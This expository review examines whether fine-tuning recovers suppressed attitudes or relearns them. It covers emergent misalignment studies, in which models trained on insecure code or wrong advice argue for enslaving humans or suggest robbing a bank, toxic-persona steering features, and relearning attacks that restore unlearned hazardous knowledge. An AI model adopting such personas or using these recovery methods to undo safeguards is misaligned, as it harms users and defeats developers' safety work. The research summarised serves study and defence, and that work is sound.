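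Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule, so the logarithm needs other support, and the one-token formula from Huang and colleagues' theory of rebound provides a little. While the expression in the formula's brackets stays roughly constant, each training step adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Getting from a probability of 0.0001 to one half would then take about twice as many steps as getting there from 0.01.

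The relearning explanation is less plausible under other learning rules. Suppose training could adjust only one number, the log-odds of the stereotyping writers as a group. Writers with almost no weight get almost none of the credit for a correct prediction, so the early steps would be tiny, and the model that started at 0.0001 would need about a hundred times as many steps as the other model. Real models have billions of adjustable numbers and may behave like either case, so experiments have to measure how fast relearning is.

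### Measuring what fine-tuning adds

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model takes from its training data, in order to distinguish fine-tuning that *elicits* a capability the model already had from fine-tuning that *teaches* it a new one. Test scores are a poor guide to this difference, because a model with a hidden capability and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve.

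The measure comes from an imaginary exchange of messages. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. She sends him the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so the more the model expects an answer, the fewer bits it takes to send. After each answer, they both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical. Later answers usually take fewer bits as a result.

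*Excess description length*, or EDL, is the total cost of sending the answers minus what the same number of new answers would cost with the fully trained model:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − *n* · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the number of bits needed to encode answer yᵢ to question xᵢ before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of answers, and L_test(θ*) is the average number of bits needed to encode a new answer using the trained model. If four answers take 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and new answers then take 0.5 bits each, the EDL is 5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3 bits. Those three bits are the part of the message that improved the model's predictions of answers it hadn't seen.

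Random answers show why the subtraction matters. If a coin flip decides each yes-or-no answer, Alice needs one bit to send each one. Even if the model memorised them all, she would still need one bit for each new answer, so the EDL is zero on average, however long training takes.

The case most relevant to relearning is what Donoway and colleagues call *hypothesis collapse*. Suppose a model represents eight possible rules for assigning genders to hospital staff and considers them equally likely. Seven of the rules make the nurse in the next anecdote a man, and one makes the nurse a woman. If the nurse is a woman, only that one rule survives, and the model can apply it to every later story. The model gave that outcome a probability of 1/8, so it carries three bits of information, even though only two answers are possible. Donoway and colleagues cap the contribution of a single example at the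 logarithm of the number of possible answers, but that limit holds on average, and a surprising answer can exceed it.

To learn the attitude just as fast, a model needs to have the right rule among its candidates, but it needn't ever have followed that rule by default. Knowledge of the stereotype could supply the rule. One anecdote might then change how the model treats nurses in general, because it indicates which of several familiar kinds of writer to imitate.

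### Does choosing a known attitude count as eliciting it?

Donoway and colleagues report large differences between eliciting a capability and teaching one, in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models of 1 to 14 billion weights. As the dataset grew, the EDL per token fell steadily when fine-tuning elicited a capability, but rose at first when it taught one. They explain the rise by considering a skill with many separate parts, most of which the model must encounter before it can do well on new questions. In their simplest version, with *K* equally common parts, the EDL per example peaks after about 1.79*K* examples.

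The companion paper, *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026), found that eliciting took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Sometimes a single example elicited a large share of what a model could do. The tests covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) also found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

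One experiment by Donoway and colleagues comes close to the relearning explanation. They first taught models a skill in another form, such as multiplication written with operator signs. Training on the target task then looked like eliciting a skill rather than teaching one, and it needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. A model can therefore learn a behaviour from little information, even if it has never shown that behaviour, as long as it has learned something closely related. But the earlier training made the models practise multiplication rather than just telling them that other people multiply, so a supporter of recovery could say that it gave them a disposition to multiply.

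The contrast between eliciting and teaching concerns what a model *can* do, which is the same under recovery and relearning. A model that kept the nurse stereotype and a model that only knows about it can both write the stereotyped story, so by the standard of these papers, fine-tuning would elicit the story from either. A low EDL would show that the anecdotes didn't teach the model everything about nurses and gender from scratch, but neither recovery nor relearning requires that they did.

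In the blend of two kinds of writer, an ideal learner learning from the stereotyping writers would absorb at most log₂(1/*w*) bits on average, where *w* is those writers' starting weight. That limit is about 6.6 bits for a weight of 0.01 and 13.3 bits for 0.0001. These limits differ by a factor of two, while eliciting and teaching differ by factors of ten or more in the experiments. Someone who measured 10 bits in a single suppressed model could not tell which explanation the result supported.

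*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task. This measure would probably have the same problem with attitudes. A one-line instruction to write like someone who thinks nursing is women's work is a very short program, and it should work on any model that knows the stereotype.

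EDL could still be useful for comparing two models. If a suppressed model absorbed 7 bits from the anecdotes and a control model with the same knowledge absorbed 13, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of what the old attitude contributed. Both models would have to be trained the same way, since EDL depends on details like the learning rate. Researchers should also count only the words that carry the answer, as Donoway and colleagues advise, here the ones that reveal the nurse's gender. Otherwise much of the total would come from learning how old hospital anecdotes are written.

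### Broad attitudes from narrow data

The arithmetic shows that relearning could be fast, but not that models do take up attitudes they haven't held. The best evidence that they do comes from research on emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The trained model argued for enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Matched controls didn't show the effect.

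In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated this at OpenAI with code and eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each kind of advice, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions and gave each one a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on each set of answers and tested them on 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

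The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and the copies trained on correct answers to the same questions did not, which shows that the change came from the content of the answers and not from fine-tuning as such. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. After training on bad advice about cars, a model asked for quick ways to make money began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000, making a quarter of the health answers wrong was enough to cause mild misalignment, but for code, the share had to reach three quarters.

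Other groups found similar jumps in different models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, from 0.0% to 40.7%. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports models that were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time. The effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights, and it could be produced with a *rank-1 adapter*, about the smallest change this kind of fine-tuning can make to a table of weights.

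Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues give the clearest comparison with controls in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They trained four open models on 5,400 answers in medicine, law or security. Each misaligned copy had a counterpart trained on good answers from the same field. They asked each copy eight open-ended questions and sampled 30 answers per question. The table gives the lowest and highest share of misaligned answers across the three fields.

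| Model | After good answers | After subtly harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–0.42% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0–0.42% | 20.7–26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–0.42% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 25.4–35.0% |

Vetter and colleagues also review stranger cases. Woodruff found in 2025 that training on purely aesthetic preferences could cause emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues showed that one model's traits can pass to another through seemingly unrelated data, which is called *subliminal learning*. The return of an old stereotype after training on recipes would therefore be weaker evidence of recovery than it seems, at least if another model wrote the recipes.

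Emergent misalignment is also sensitive to details that should be irrelevant. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, returned to good behaviour within 40 safe examples and then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. Similar differences in training data could distort any comparison between the speed of recovery and the speed of relearning.

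### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues also investigated why such narrow data has such broad effects. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a model's internal activity into many features, a lot of which correspond to something a person can recognise. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while processing text from its pretraining data, then looked for features that became more active after they trained the model on wrong answers.

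They picked 1,000 candidates from 2.1 million features and narrowed these to ten that strongly affected misalignment. They tested each feature by *steering*, which means adding it to or subtracting it from the model's activity while the model writes. The strongest feature responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned without any training, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their bad behaviour. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

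They suggest that pretraining teaches a model many personas, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on wrong advice then amplifies a bad persona because that makes the wrong advice easier to predict. Since that persona also behaves badly in other ways, the model becomes bad far beyond the training examples. This is the same blend of writers as before, except that the writer whose weight increases is a villain instead of the person who stereotypes nurses.

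Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The grader returned only a score for each answer, so the model had no malicious text to copy. It still became misaligned in many of the areas they tested. They concluded that broad misalignment may be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

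Vetter and colleagues found comparable features in the four open models. Adding a single feature to an aligned copy of Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after harmful training. Only about a fifth of their hand-picked candidates caused any misalignment. As a check, they steered three of the models with 50 randomly chosen features each. The random features led to average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked ones, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model's activity.

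A search of a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features turned up stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. Training on stories about villains may be enough for a model to learn the persona, but making it the default may take examples of an assistant behaving that way. The customer's hospital anecdotes might therefore have less effect as plain text than as answers to requests for a story.

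Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but training on upvoted answers also did, to a lesser extent, so some of the effect does not come from bad content.

### Were the personas weak dispositions already?

A supporter of recovery can reply that these models did hold the attitudes, only weakly. GPT-4o had a toxic persona feature from pretraining, before anyone trained it on insecure code. Fine-tuning then strengthened that feature, which sounds more like recovery than learning.

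Clean test results can't rule this out. Vetter and colleagues judged 240 answers from each model, and a model that gave misaligned answers 1% of the time would still have about a 9% chance of giving none in 240. In the illustration, the model that kept the attitude started with that same 1% weight. Pooling the results gives a more precise estimate. The twelve copies trained on good answers gave three misaligned answers out of 2,880, or about 0.1%. But even a starting weight of 0.1% would pass 50% after only three examples.

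Internal measurements also give the reply some support. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, the toxic persona became more active with only 5% bad answers, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. A persona can evidently grow stronger inside a model before it shows in the model's answers.

Zhang and colleagues looked for traces of pretraining in the misaligned models' answers. Across more than a thousand ordinary user questions, and another 320 designed to test for harmfulness, the misaligned models' scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the pretrained models' scores on the same questions. A model's internal response to a question before the harmful training also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in its later scores. The model's earlier state therefore affects where misalignment appears. But a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to only 9% of the variation,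 and different training sets made the same model misaligned in different places, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the new data also matters.

This reply proves too much. Besides villains, the ten features that Wang and colleagues identified included one for scathing reviews and one for understatement in fiction. If having such a feature means that a model is weakly disposed to act that way, then GPT-4o is weakly disposed to be a spiteful critic, and presumably a generous one too. Every model trained on text about an attitude would hold that attitude, and stereotype knowledge would be no different from a weak attitude. Recovery and relearning would then predict the same speed for every well-known attitude, so a fast rebound would have a likelihood ratio of one.

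Recovery is a separate explanation only if alignment training leaves a former default with more weight than an attitude the model has only read about. The emergent misalignment experiments don't test this directly, since none compares a model that used to be malicious with one that never was. They also don't show that models learn malice as fast as a trained-out attitude rebounds. Wang and colleagues' mildest mixture that produced misalignment contained 1,500 wrong health answers, while the customer in the nurse case needed only a few hundred anecdotes, but the behaviours are too different for this comparison to mean much.

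Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o without safety training. If training on bad advice worked mainly by undoing safety training, it should have had less to undo in this version. Before fine-tuning, the model had a misalignment score of 7%, about half of it from recommending suicide to people who had asked for help with ordinary problems, but it wasn't broadly misaligned. After training on wrong answers, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a version of o3-mini without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the safety-trained one. These results suggest that a model can acquire a broad attitude without ever having had it suppressed. Neither result suggests that safety training was holding back a general malice that fine-tuning then released.

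Stereotypes about nurses may be different from villains. Pretrained models make nurses women by default, but they don't usually answer questions as villains, even though villains are common in fiction. Alignment training could therefore have left the stereotype with more weight than any villain had. The stereotype is also much more common in ordinary writing, so even a model without that default would know the stereotype extremely well.

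## What did relearning attacks on unlearned models show?

Researchers who try to remove facts from trained models face the same ambiguity. They train a model until it no longer states a fact, then fine-tune it a little on something else, and the model states the fact again. In a few of these experiments, they could also build a model that never had the information and give it the same fine-tuning.

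### Unlearning and the retrained reference model

*Machine unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The demand comes partly from privacy law, which lets people in the EU ask companies to delete their personal data. Developers also want to remove copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge. The data to remove is called the *forget set*, and the rest of the training data is called the *retain set*.

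The most reliable unlearning method is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This *retrained reference model* costs too much for large language models, so most methods adjust the existing model instead. Gradient ascent, for example, runs training in reverse on the forget set, which makes the model worse at predicting that data.

The retrained model is also the standard for success. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tried to make small image classifiers forget 100 pictures from one class. Classifiers retrained without those pictures still recognised most of them, because they had learned from similar ones. They misclassified 15.3% of the removed pictures when these were celebrity faces and 19.3% when they were everyday objects. A method that made the classifier get all 100 wrong would have gone too far, and might have revealed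 which pictures someone had asked to remove.

Golatkar and colleagues also measured *relearning time*, the number of passes through the forgotten data that a model needs before its loss on that data falls to a fixed threshold. Two simple methods did well on error rates, but the models relearned the data very quickly, which suggested that the methods had removed little information. Models relearned more slowly after methods that added noise to the weights, at a speed closer to that of a model that had never seen the data.

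That early test rightly compared the unlearned model with a retrained one, but relearning time can be measured without that comparison. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) lists relearning time among the popular measures of forgetting, with a longer time counting as better. A survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), describes the *Anamnesis Index*, which keeps the comparison by dividing the unlearned model's relearning time by the retrained model's. If the unlearned model needs 4 passes and the retrained one needs 20, the index is 0.2, and a value that far below 1 suggests that information remains.

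### What a number of steps can't show

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, argue that the main problem with relearning time is the lack of a reliable baseline. Without one, the number of steps a model takes to relearn facts can't show whether a method removed them or only hid them. Slow relearning isn't proof of removal, because some methods make a model harder to fine-tune. Fine-tuning on the forgotten facts may also simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger's test avoids this last problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

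Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting *reversible* if fine-tuning nearly restores the model's original performance on the forgotten data. They trained Yi-6B, an open language model, to unlearn a collection of paper abstracts and computer code. One method lowered its accuracy on this material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and a round of fine-tuning raised it back to about 77%.

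But the model was fine-tuned on the whole forget set, so a model that had never seen the abstracts might also have reached 77%. The forgetting would have counted as reversible even if the model had learned the abstracts from scratch. Xu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on retained or unrelated data restored performance more slowly. This could be because the model learned something new from the forget set, or because the forget set was a better reminder of what it already knew.

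### Recovery from retained data alone

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. Most of their experiments used a network with about 11 million weights and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They made the network forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class, then fine-tuned it only on the retain set, which contained none of those 500 pictures.

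The retrained reference model got nearly all typical pictures right without having seen them, because any classifier trained on thousands of aeroplanes will recognise another ordinary one. Most randomly chosen pictures were also typical, so Siddiqui and colleagues concentrated on atypical ones, which a classifier tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. The reference model got slightly under half of these right.

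Several unlearning methods lowered the original network's accuracy on the forgotten pictures to around 50%, about the same as the reference model's. Fine-tuning on the retain set then raised the network's accuracy on those pictures to nearly 100%, while the reference model stayed at around 50% after the same fine-tuning. The same difference appeared when the forgotten pictures came from all ten classes. A method designed to resist this kind of fine-tuning gave no additional protection.

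This comparison rules out relearning from the new data. Both models had trained on the retained pictures before, and both trained on them again. If those pictures had been enough to teach a model to classify the odd aeroplanes, the reference model would have learned to classify them too. Only the unlearned model had ever trained on the forgotten pictures, so its extra correct answers must have come from something this training left in the weights.

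The retained pictures may have repaired damage that unlearning did to the network's general ability to recognise aeroplanes, but that can't explain the rise above 50%. A model that never saw the forgotten pictures reaches 50% through general ability alone.

The reference model is also useful when the new data does teach something. When Siddiqui and colleagues added some of the forgotten aeroplanes to the fine-tuning data and tested the models on the rest, the reference model improved slightly. That improvement estimates ordinary learning, and the unlearned networks' gains beyond it estimate recovery.

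They also replaced the retain set with similar pictures the network had never trained on. The forgotten pictures still came back, but less strongly, especially when the new data included few or none of the forgotten pictures. Data a model has already trained on seems to restore what it forgot better than similar new data does. In the nurse case, a sample of the model's pretraining text might bring back more of an old attitude than a customer's new anecdotes, even if the sample never mentioned nurses.

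### Staying close to the original weights

To find what the vulnerable methods had in common, Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance between the network's weights before and after unlearning. Methods that left the network vulnerable had barely moved the weights, while more resistant methods had moved them further.

They also tested networks at points along the straight line between the original weights and the unlearned ones. With SCRUB, a vulnerable method, accuracy stayed high along the whole line, whereas it collapsed midway between the original network and the retrained one. The vulnerable networks seem to have stayed in the same region of good solutions as the original, where a little training on the old data could take them back.

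To test this idea, they designed methods that move the network away from the original. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set, and the other directly rewards distance from the original. Networks trained with either method resisted recovery much better than those trained with existing methods, but were less accurate on new pictures. A third method, which created a barrier along the straight line without moving the weights as far, was less effective. These interventions are better evidence than the correlation alone, though noise may work by destroying information rather than by adding distance.

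*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in larger image classifiers. The internal representations of every unlearned model were closer to those of the original model than to those of the retrained model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that evaluators should therefore compare unlearned models' internals, not only their outputs, with those of a retrained reference model.

### Loosely related data in language models

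In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noted that earlier tests on language models often involved fine-tuning on the same data the model was meant to forget, so a returning answer could have been either learned from scratch or triggered from memory. They instead used related data that didn't contain the answers, an approach now known as *benign relearning*.

In one experiment, researchers made Llama-2-7B unlearn a collection of Harry Potter material. They then fine-tuned it on passages from the collection, leaving out every sentence with the name "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character defends the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before this fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" afterwards. Fine-tuning recovered missing names more than 70% of the time if the unlearning had been light, and less often if it had gone further. In another experiment,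 fine-tuning an unlearned model on general public articles restored most of the quality of its answers to hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions.

A smaller experiment suggests how this could happen. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on strings of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept appearing, then had it unlearn strings of male names, including that pair. They then fine-tuned it on strings that stopped at "Anthony". The model became more likely to continue with "Mark", although the new data didn't contain that name. If the pair had appeared seven times in the original training, the model produced it for all 100 test prompts after 17 steps. The rate was 97% for five appearances, 23% for three and 0% for one.

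Hu and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning lowers the probability of each word but leaves the link between the words intact, so restoring "Anthony" also restores "Mark". They had no retrained reference model here, but the pair that had appeared only once is a partial substitute. There was little of that pair to recover, and similar fine-tuning recovered nothing.

A reference model is less necessary for interpreting the Hermione result than it would be for an attitude. A model is very unlikely to produce that exact name by chance, so if the name isn't in the new data, it almost certainly came from the weights. But when a model makes a fictional nurse a man or a woman, there are only two options, and it can arrive at the stereotyped one for many reasons.

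Hu and colleagues also tried different kinds of fine-tuning data in the names experiment. English text ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair every time, female English names 20% of the time, and gibberish 9%. They concluded that related data works better. But a list of female names resembles a list of male names in format as well as topic.

### Syntax more than topic

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, separated the two by re-examining BLUR, a benchmark on which data closer in topic to the unlearned material seemed to bring back more of it. BLUR trained on each dataset for one full pass, so larger datasets got more training steps, and it measured performance only at the end, although recovery often peaked earlier. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and used the best result from each, most of the advantage of closer data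 disappeared. "Lorem ipsum" filler text brought back the Harry Potter material about as well as descriptions of Harry did.

They then ran a direct comparison on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned the whole set, made it unlearn ten authors and tested whether it could still give those authors' full names. They trained one group of models on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and another group on questions that asked for the full names of different authors. On a scale from 0 to 1 based on how many characters one would have to edit, the first group's questions had a similarity of 0.23 to the test questions, and the second group's had 0.45.

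Under all three unlearning methods, training on questions with the same form brought back more names than training on the same authors did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same authors recovered no names, even with many relearning steps, while training on questions about other authors restored the names within a few steps.

The birthplace questions contain the forgotten names, which makes this stronger evidence for recovery. If the models had been relearning from the content of the new data, those questions should have helped more. Instead, the names came back after training on text that didn't contain them.

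Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrases in the answers, such as "The full name of the author is", and had affected the names less. Training on the same phrases about other authors restored the phrases, and the names then came back too. When they paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, 50 steps were enough to prevent any of the forgotten content from returning.

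They also tried safety training, which teaches a model to refuse, as a substitute for unlearning. It was far more vulnerable than unlearning to questions with the same form. Safety training is the method in these experiments closest to alignment training, so attitudes may be at least as easy to recover as facts.

Control data for an attitude therefore has to match the relearning data in format and number of training steps. Suppose a model goes back to writing nurses as women after training on the hospital anecdotes but not after training on a set of recipes. The difference could come from what the anecdotes say about nurses, or from their format, since recipes look nothing like stories. Anecdotes of the same length and style about dogs or bad weather would be a better control. If they brought the female nurses back too, the content about nurses couldn't be the explanation.

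### Relearning measured against a reference model

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, report relearning as a ratio. They trained image generators to stop producing one category of picture, then fine-tuned them for 50 steps on 20 examples of it. A reference model trained only on the retained data had the same fine-tuning. The ratio is

*R* = |*p*₅₀ − *p*₀| / |*q*₅₀ − *q*₀|

where *p* is the share of the unlearned model's pictures that show the category, *q* is the same share for the reference model, and the subscripts count fine-tuning steps. A ratio well above 1 means that the category came back more readily than a model without that history would have learned it.

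For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the forgotten category was faces labelled male, and four unlearning methods had ratios between 1.33 and 1.53. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the category was the digit 1, and six methods had ratios between 0 and 0.32. The same methods therefore left usable traces with CelebA but not with MNIST. Each ratio comes from one run and 128 generated pictures, enough to distinguish the two collections but not to rank the methods.

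Perfect unlearning would produce a ratio of about 1, not 0.3, because a model with no trace of the digit 1 should learn it as fast as the reference model. The low ratios suggest that unlearning made the digit harder for these models to learn. The ratio of 0 came from gradient ascent, which had completely wrecked the model's pictures.

Resistance to retraining could also hide recovery. Suppose alignment training leaves part of an attitude in place but also makes the model slower to learn that attitude. The two effects might cancel out, and the suppressed model would then pick up the attitude no faster than a model that never had it. This would look like evidence of relearning even though part of the attitude had survived. A fair control should therefore have had the same alignment training as the suppressed model, so that both resist to the same degree.

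### Evaluations that re-teach

The same fine-tuning can also improve a model that has nothing to recover. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other questions from the set rose significantly. The researchers had expected no improvement, because the questions concern distinct people, and they attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the benchmark.

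If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, an evaluator could easily have reported that its knowledge had come back. Siddiqui and colleagues used almost the same design, fine-tuning on one part of a dataset and testing on another, but their result means something different because their reference model didn't improve. The finding is less of a problem for Yoon and colleagues, who also used TOFU, because their models had to write out an author's exact name rather than choose among four answers.

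Feng and colleagues suspect that prompts can supply answers as well. In an earlier attack, a string of 100 tokens placed before each question raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on a test of almost 1,300 biology questions. They calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, and that the answers would take about 1,430. This shows only that the string had room for the answers. Its designers tuned it on fewer than ten questions, so it's hard to see how it could have picked up the answers to the rest.

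In a more persuasive experiment, they tuned a prompt string on a copy of a small Llama model that they had overfitted to the test, then gave the string to the ordinary Llama model, which had never unlearned anything. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. So a rise of that size in an unlearned model needn't mean that the prompt has released suppressed knowledge.

The results also depended on how answers were scored. Unlearned models that had been fine-tuned again often matched the original model when scored on the letter of the answer they chose, but some recovered much less when scored on the probability they gave to the text of each answer. Part of what came back may have been skill at multiple-choice tests. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and report how much information a test could supply, and that they test models in the ways people will use them.

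### How far the lessons apply to attitudes

The comparison that Siddiqui and colleagues made would also work for attitudes, but not with a retrained model as the reference. Suppose someone removed every text that associates nurses with women from the pretraining data and trained a new model. It would lack the attitude, but it would also have much less knowledge of the stereotype, so it would probably learn the attitude slowly. By comparison, the suppressed model would seem to have recovered the attitude even if it had kept only the knowledge. The reference model needs that knowledge without the attitude, which filtering pretraining data may not achieve.

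It would also be hard to say what belongs in the forget set. Siddiqui and colleagues chose images partly because knowledge in language models has no clear boundary and a model can infer things that no single text taught it. A stereotype is especially hard to delimit because traces of it appear in a huge number of novels, news reports and job advertisements.

Unlearning also differs from alignment training in that it aims to remove information, such as a person's address, so any information that survives is a failure. Alignment training is supposed to leave knowledge of stereotypes in place, so evidence that information survived doesn't show that the attitude did.

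In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar in which every symbol could be written in six ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other three forms, but they could still read sequences containing them and predict what came next. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the models still understood forms they no longer produced, and the relearning explanation depends on this kind of knowledge surviving.

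The distinction between typical and atypical pictures may be the most useful for designing a test. The nurse stereotype is like a typical picture of an aeroplane, and the original model's accidental habit of making pharmacists men is like an atypical one. A test could train the suppressed model and a suitable control on old text that mentions no hospital staff, then check whether the pharmacist habit returns only in the suppressed model.

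## Can retraining on some items reveal others that were held back?

One way to tell recovery from relearning is to retrain a model on part of what it lost and test it on the rest. Suppose a model has stopped stating 100 unrelated facts. If retraining it on 80 of them makes it state the other 20 as well, the new data can't have taught it those 20, so they must still have been in its weights. *Held-out recovery* is this return of suppressed items that don't appear in the new data. When the items are unrelated facts, it is good evidence that the model had retained them. It is much weaker evidence for stereotypes, because a model can often infer the missing ones from those it sees.

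### Why unpractised items return

Researchers saw this effect in small neural networks long before large language models existed. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a network to link 100 random inputs, each a string of ten zeros and ones, to 100 random outputs. They then taught it five new pairs, which interfered with the old ones, and retrained it on only some of the originals. Early in retraining, the unpractised pairs improved almost as much as the practised ones, even when the network practised only 10 of the 100.

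The unpractised pairs improved because each weight helps to store many pairs. New learning disturbs all the pairs, and practice on a few of them pushes the shared weights back towards their old values. The pairs were random, so the practised ones gave no information about the others.

This can happen even in a network with only two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Suppose it has learned to answer 1 to the input (1, 0) and 2 to the input (1, 1), which requires both weights to be 1. Interference then changes the weights to 0.4 and 1.1, so the answers become 0.4 and 1.5. Retraining on the first input alone moves *w*₁ back to 1, which changes the second answer to 2.1, much closer to 2. Retraining doesn't always help. If the weights had drifted to 0.8 and 1.5, it would have moved the second answer from 2.3 to 2.5. But it improves the second answer for about 65% of the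 directions in which the weights could drift.

Hinton and Plaut calculated that, in a network without a hidden layer, practising one random pair initially improves another about a quarter as much as practising that other pair directly would. If the network practises 50 pairs, an unpractised pair gets 50 quarters, or 12.5 units of benefit. A practised pair gets one full unit plus 49 quarters, or 13.25. The unpractised pair so improves about 94% as fast as a practised one, though this effect fades as retraining continues.

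In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) proved that recovery in linear networks can also last, provided that forgetting consists of random drift in the weights. In a network with 100 weights, relearning 50 of 100 associations removes about half of the squared error on the other 50. They distinguished this from ordinary generalisation, in which learning one set of items helps with a related set whether or not the network ever learned the second set. Free-lunch learning works even when the items are unrelated, but only if the network once learned both sets. They suggest that if the same neurons stored French and unicycling, someone who had forgotten both might improve their French by relearning to unicycle.

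There is some evidence for the effect in people. Participants in an earlier study learned a scrambled keyboard layout and forgot much of it. After relearning some of the letters, they also did better on the others. Other studies haven't found the effect, and seeing part of a memorised list can even make the rest harder to recall.

### A test for language models

In October 2024, Deeb and Roger used the same idea to test whether unlearning removes facts from a language model or only hides them. Their definition of removal starts with a question that nobody could answer from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the weights of a model that has learned it, and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

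I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where I is *mutual information*, the amount that one thing reveals about another. If the two answers are equally likely in advance and the unlearned weights always reveal which one the model learned, the mutual information is one bit. If someone with full access to the weights could do no better than toss a coin, it is zero.

Deeb and Roger estimated how much information about the facts remained in the model's weights after unlearning, because calculating it directly would require knowing how the weights would have differed if the facts had been different. They split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and made the model unlearn both. Then they retrained it on T and measured its accuracy on V, a procedure they call *retraining on T*. If the facts in T reveal nothing about those in V, high accuracy on V means that the information about V was still in the weights.

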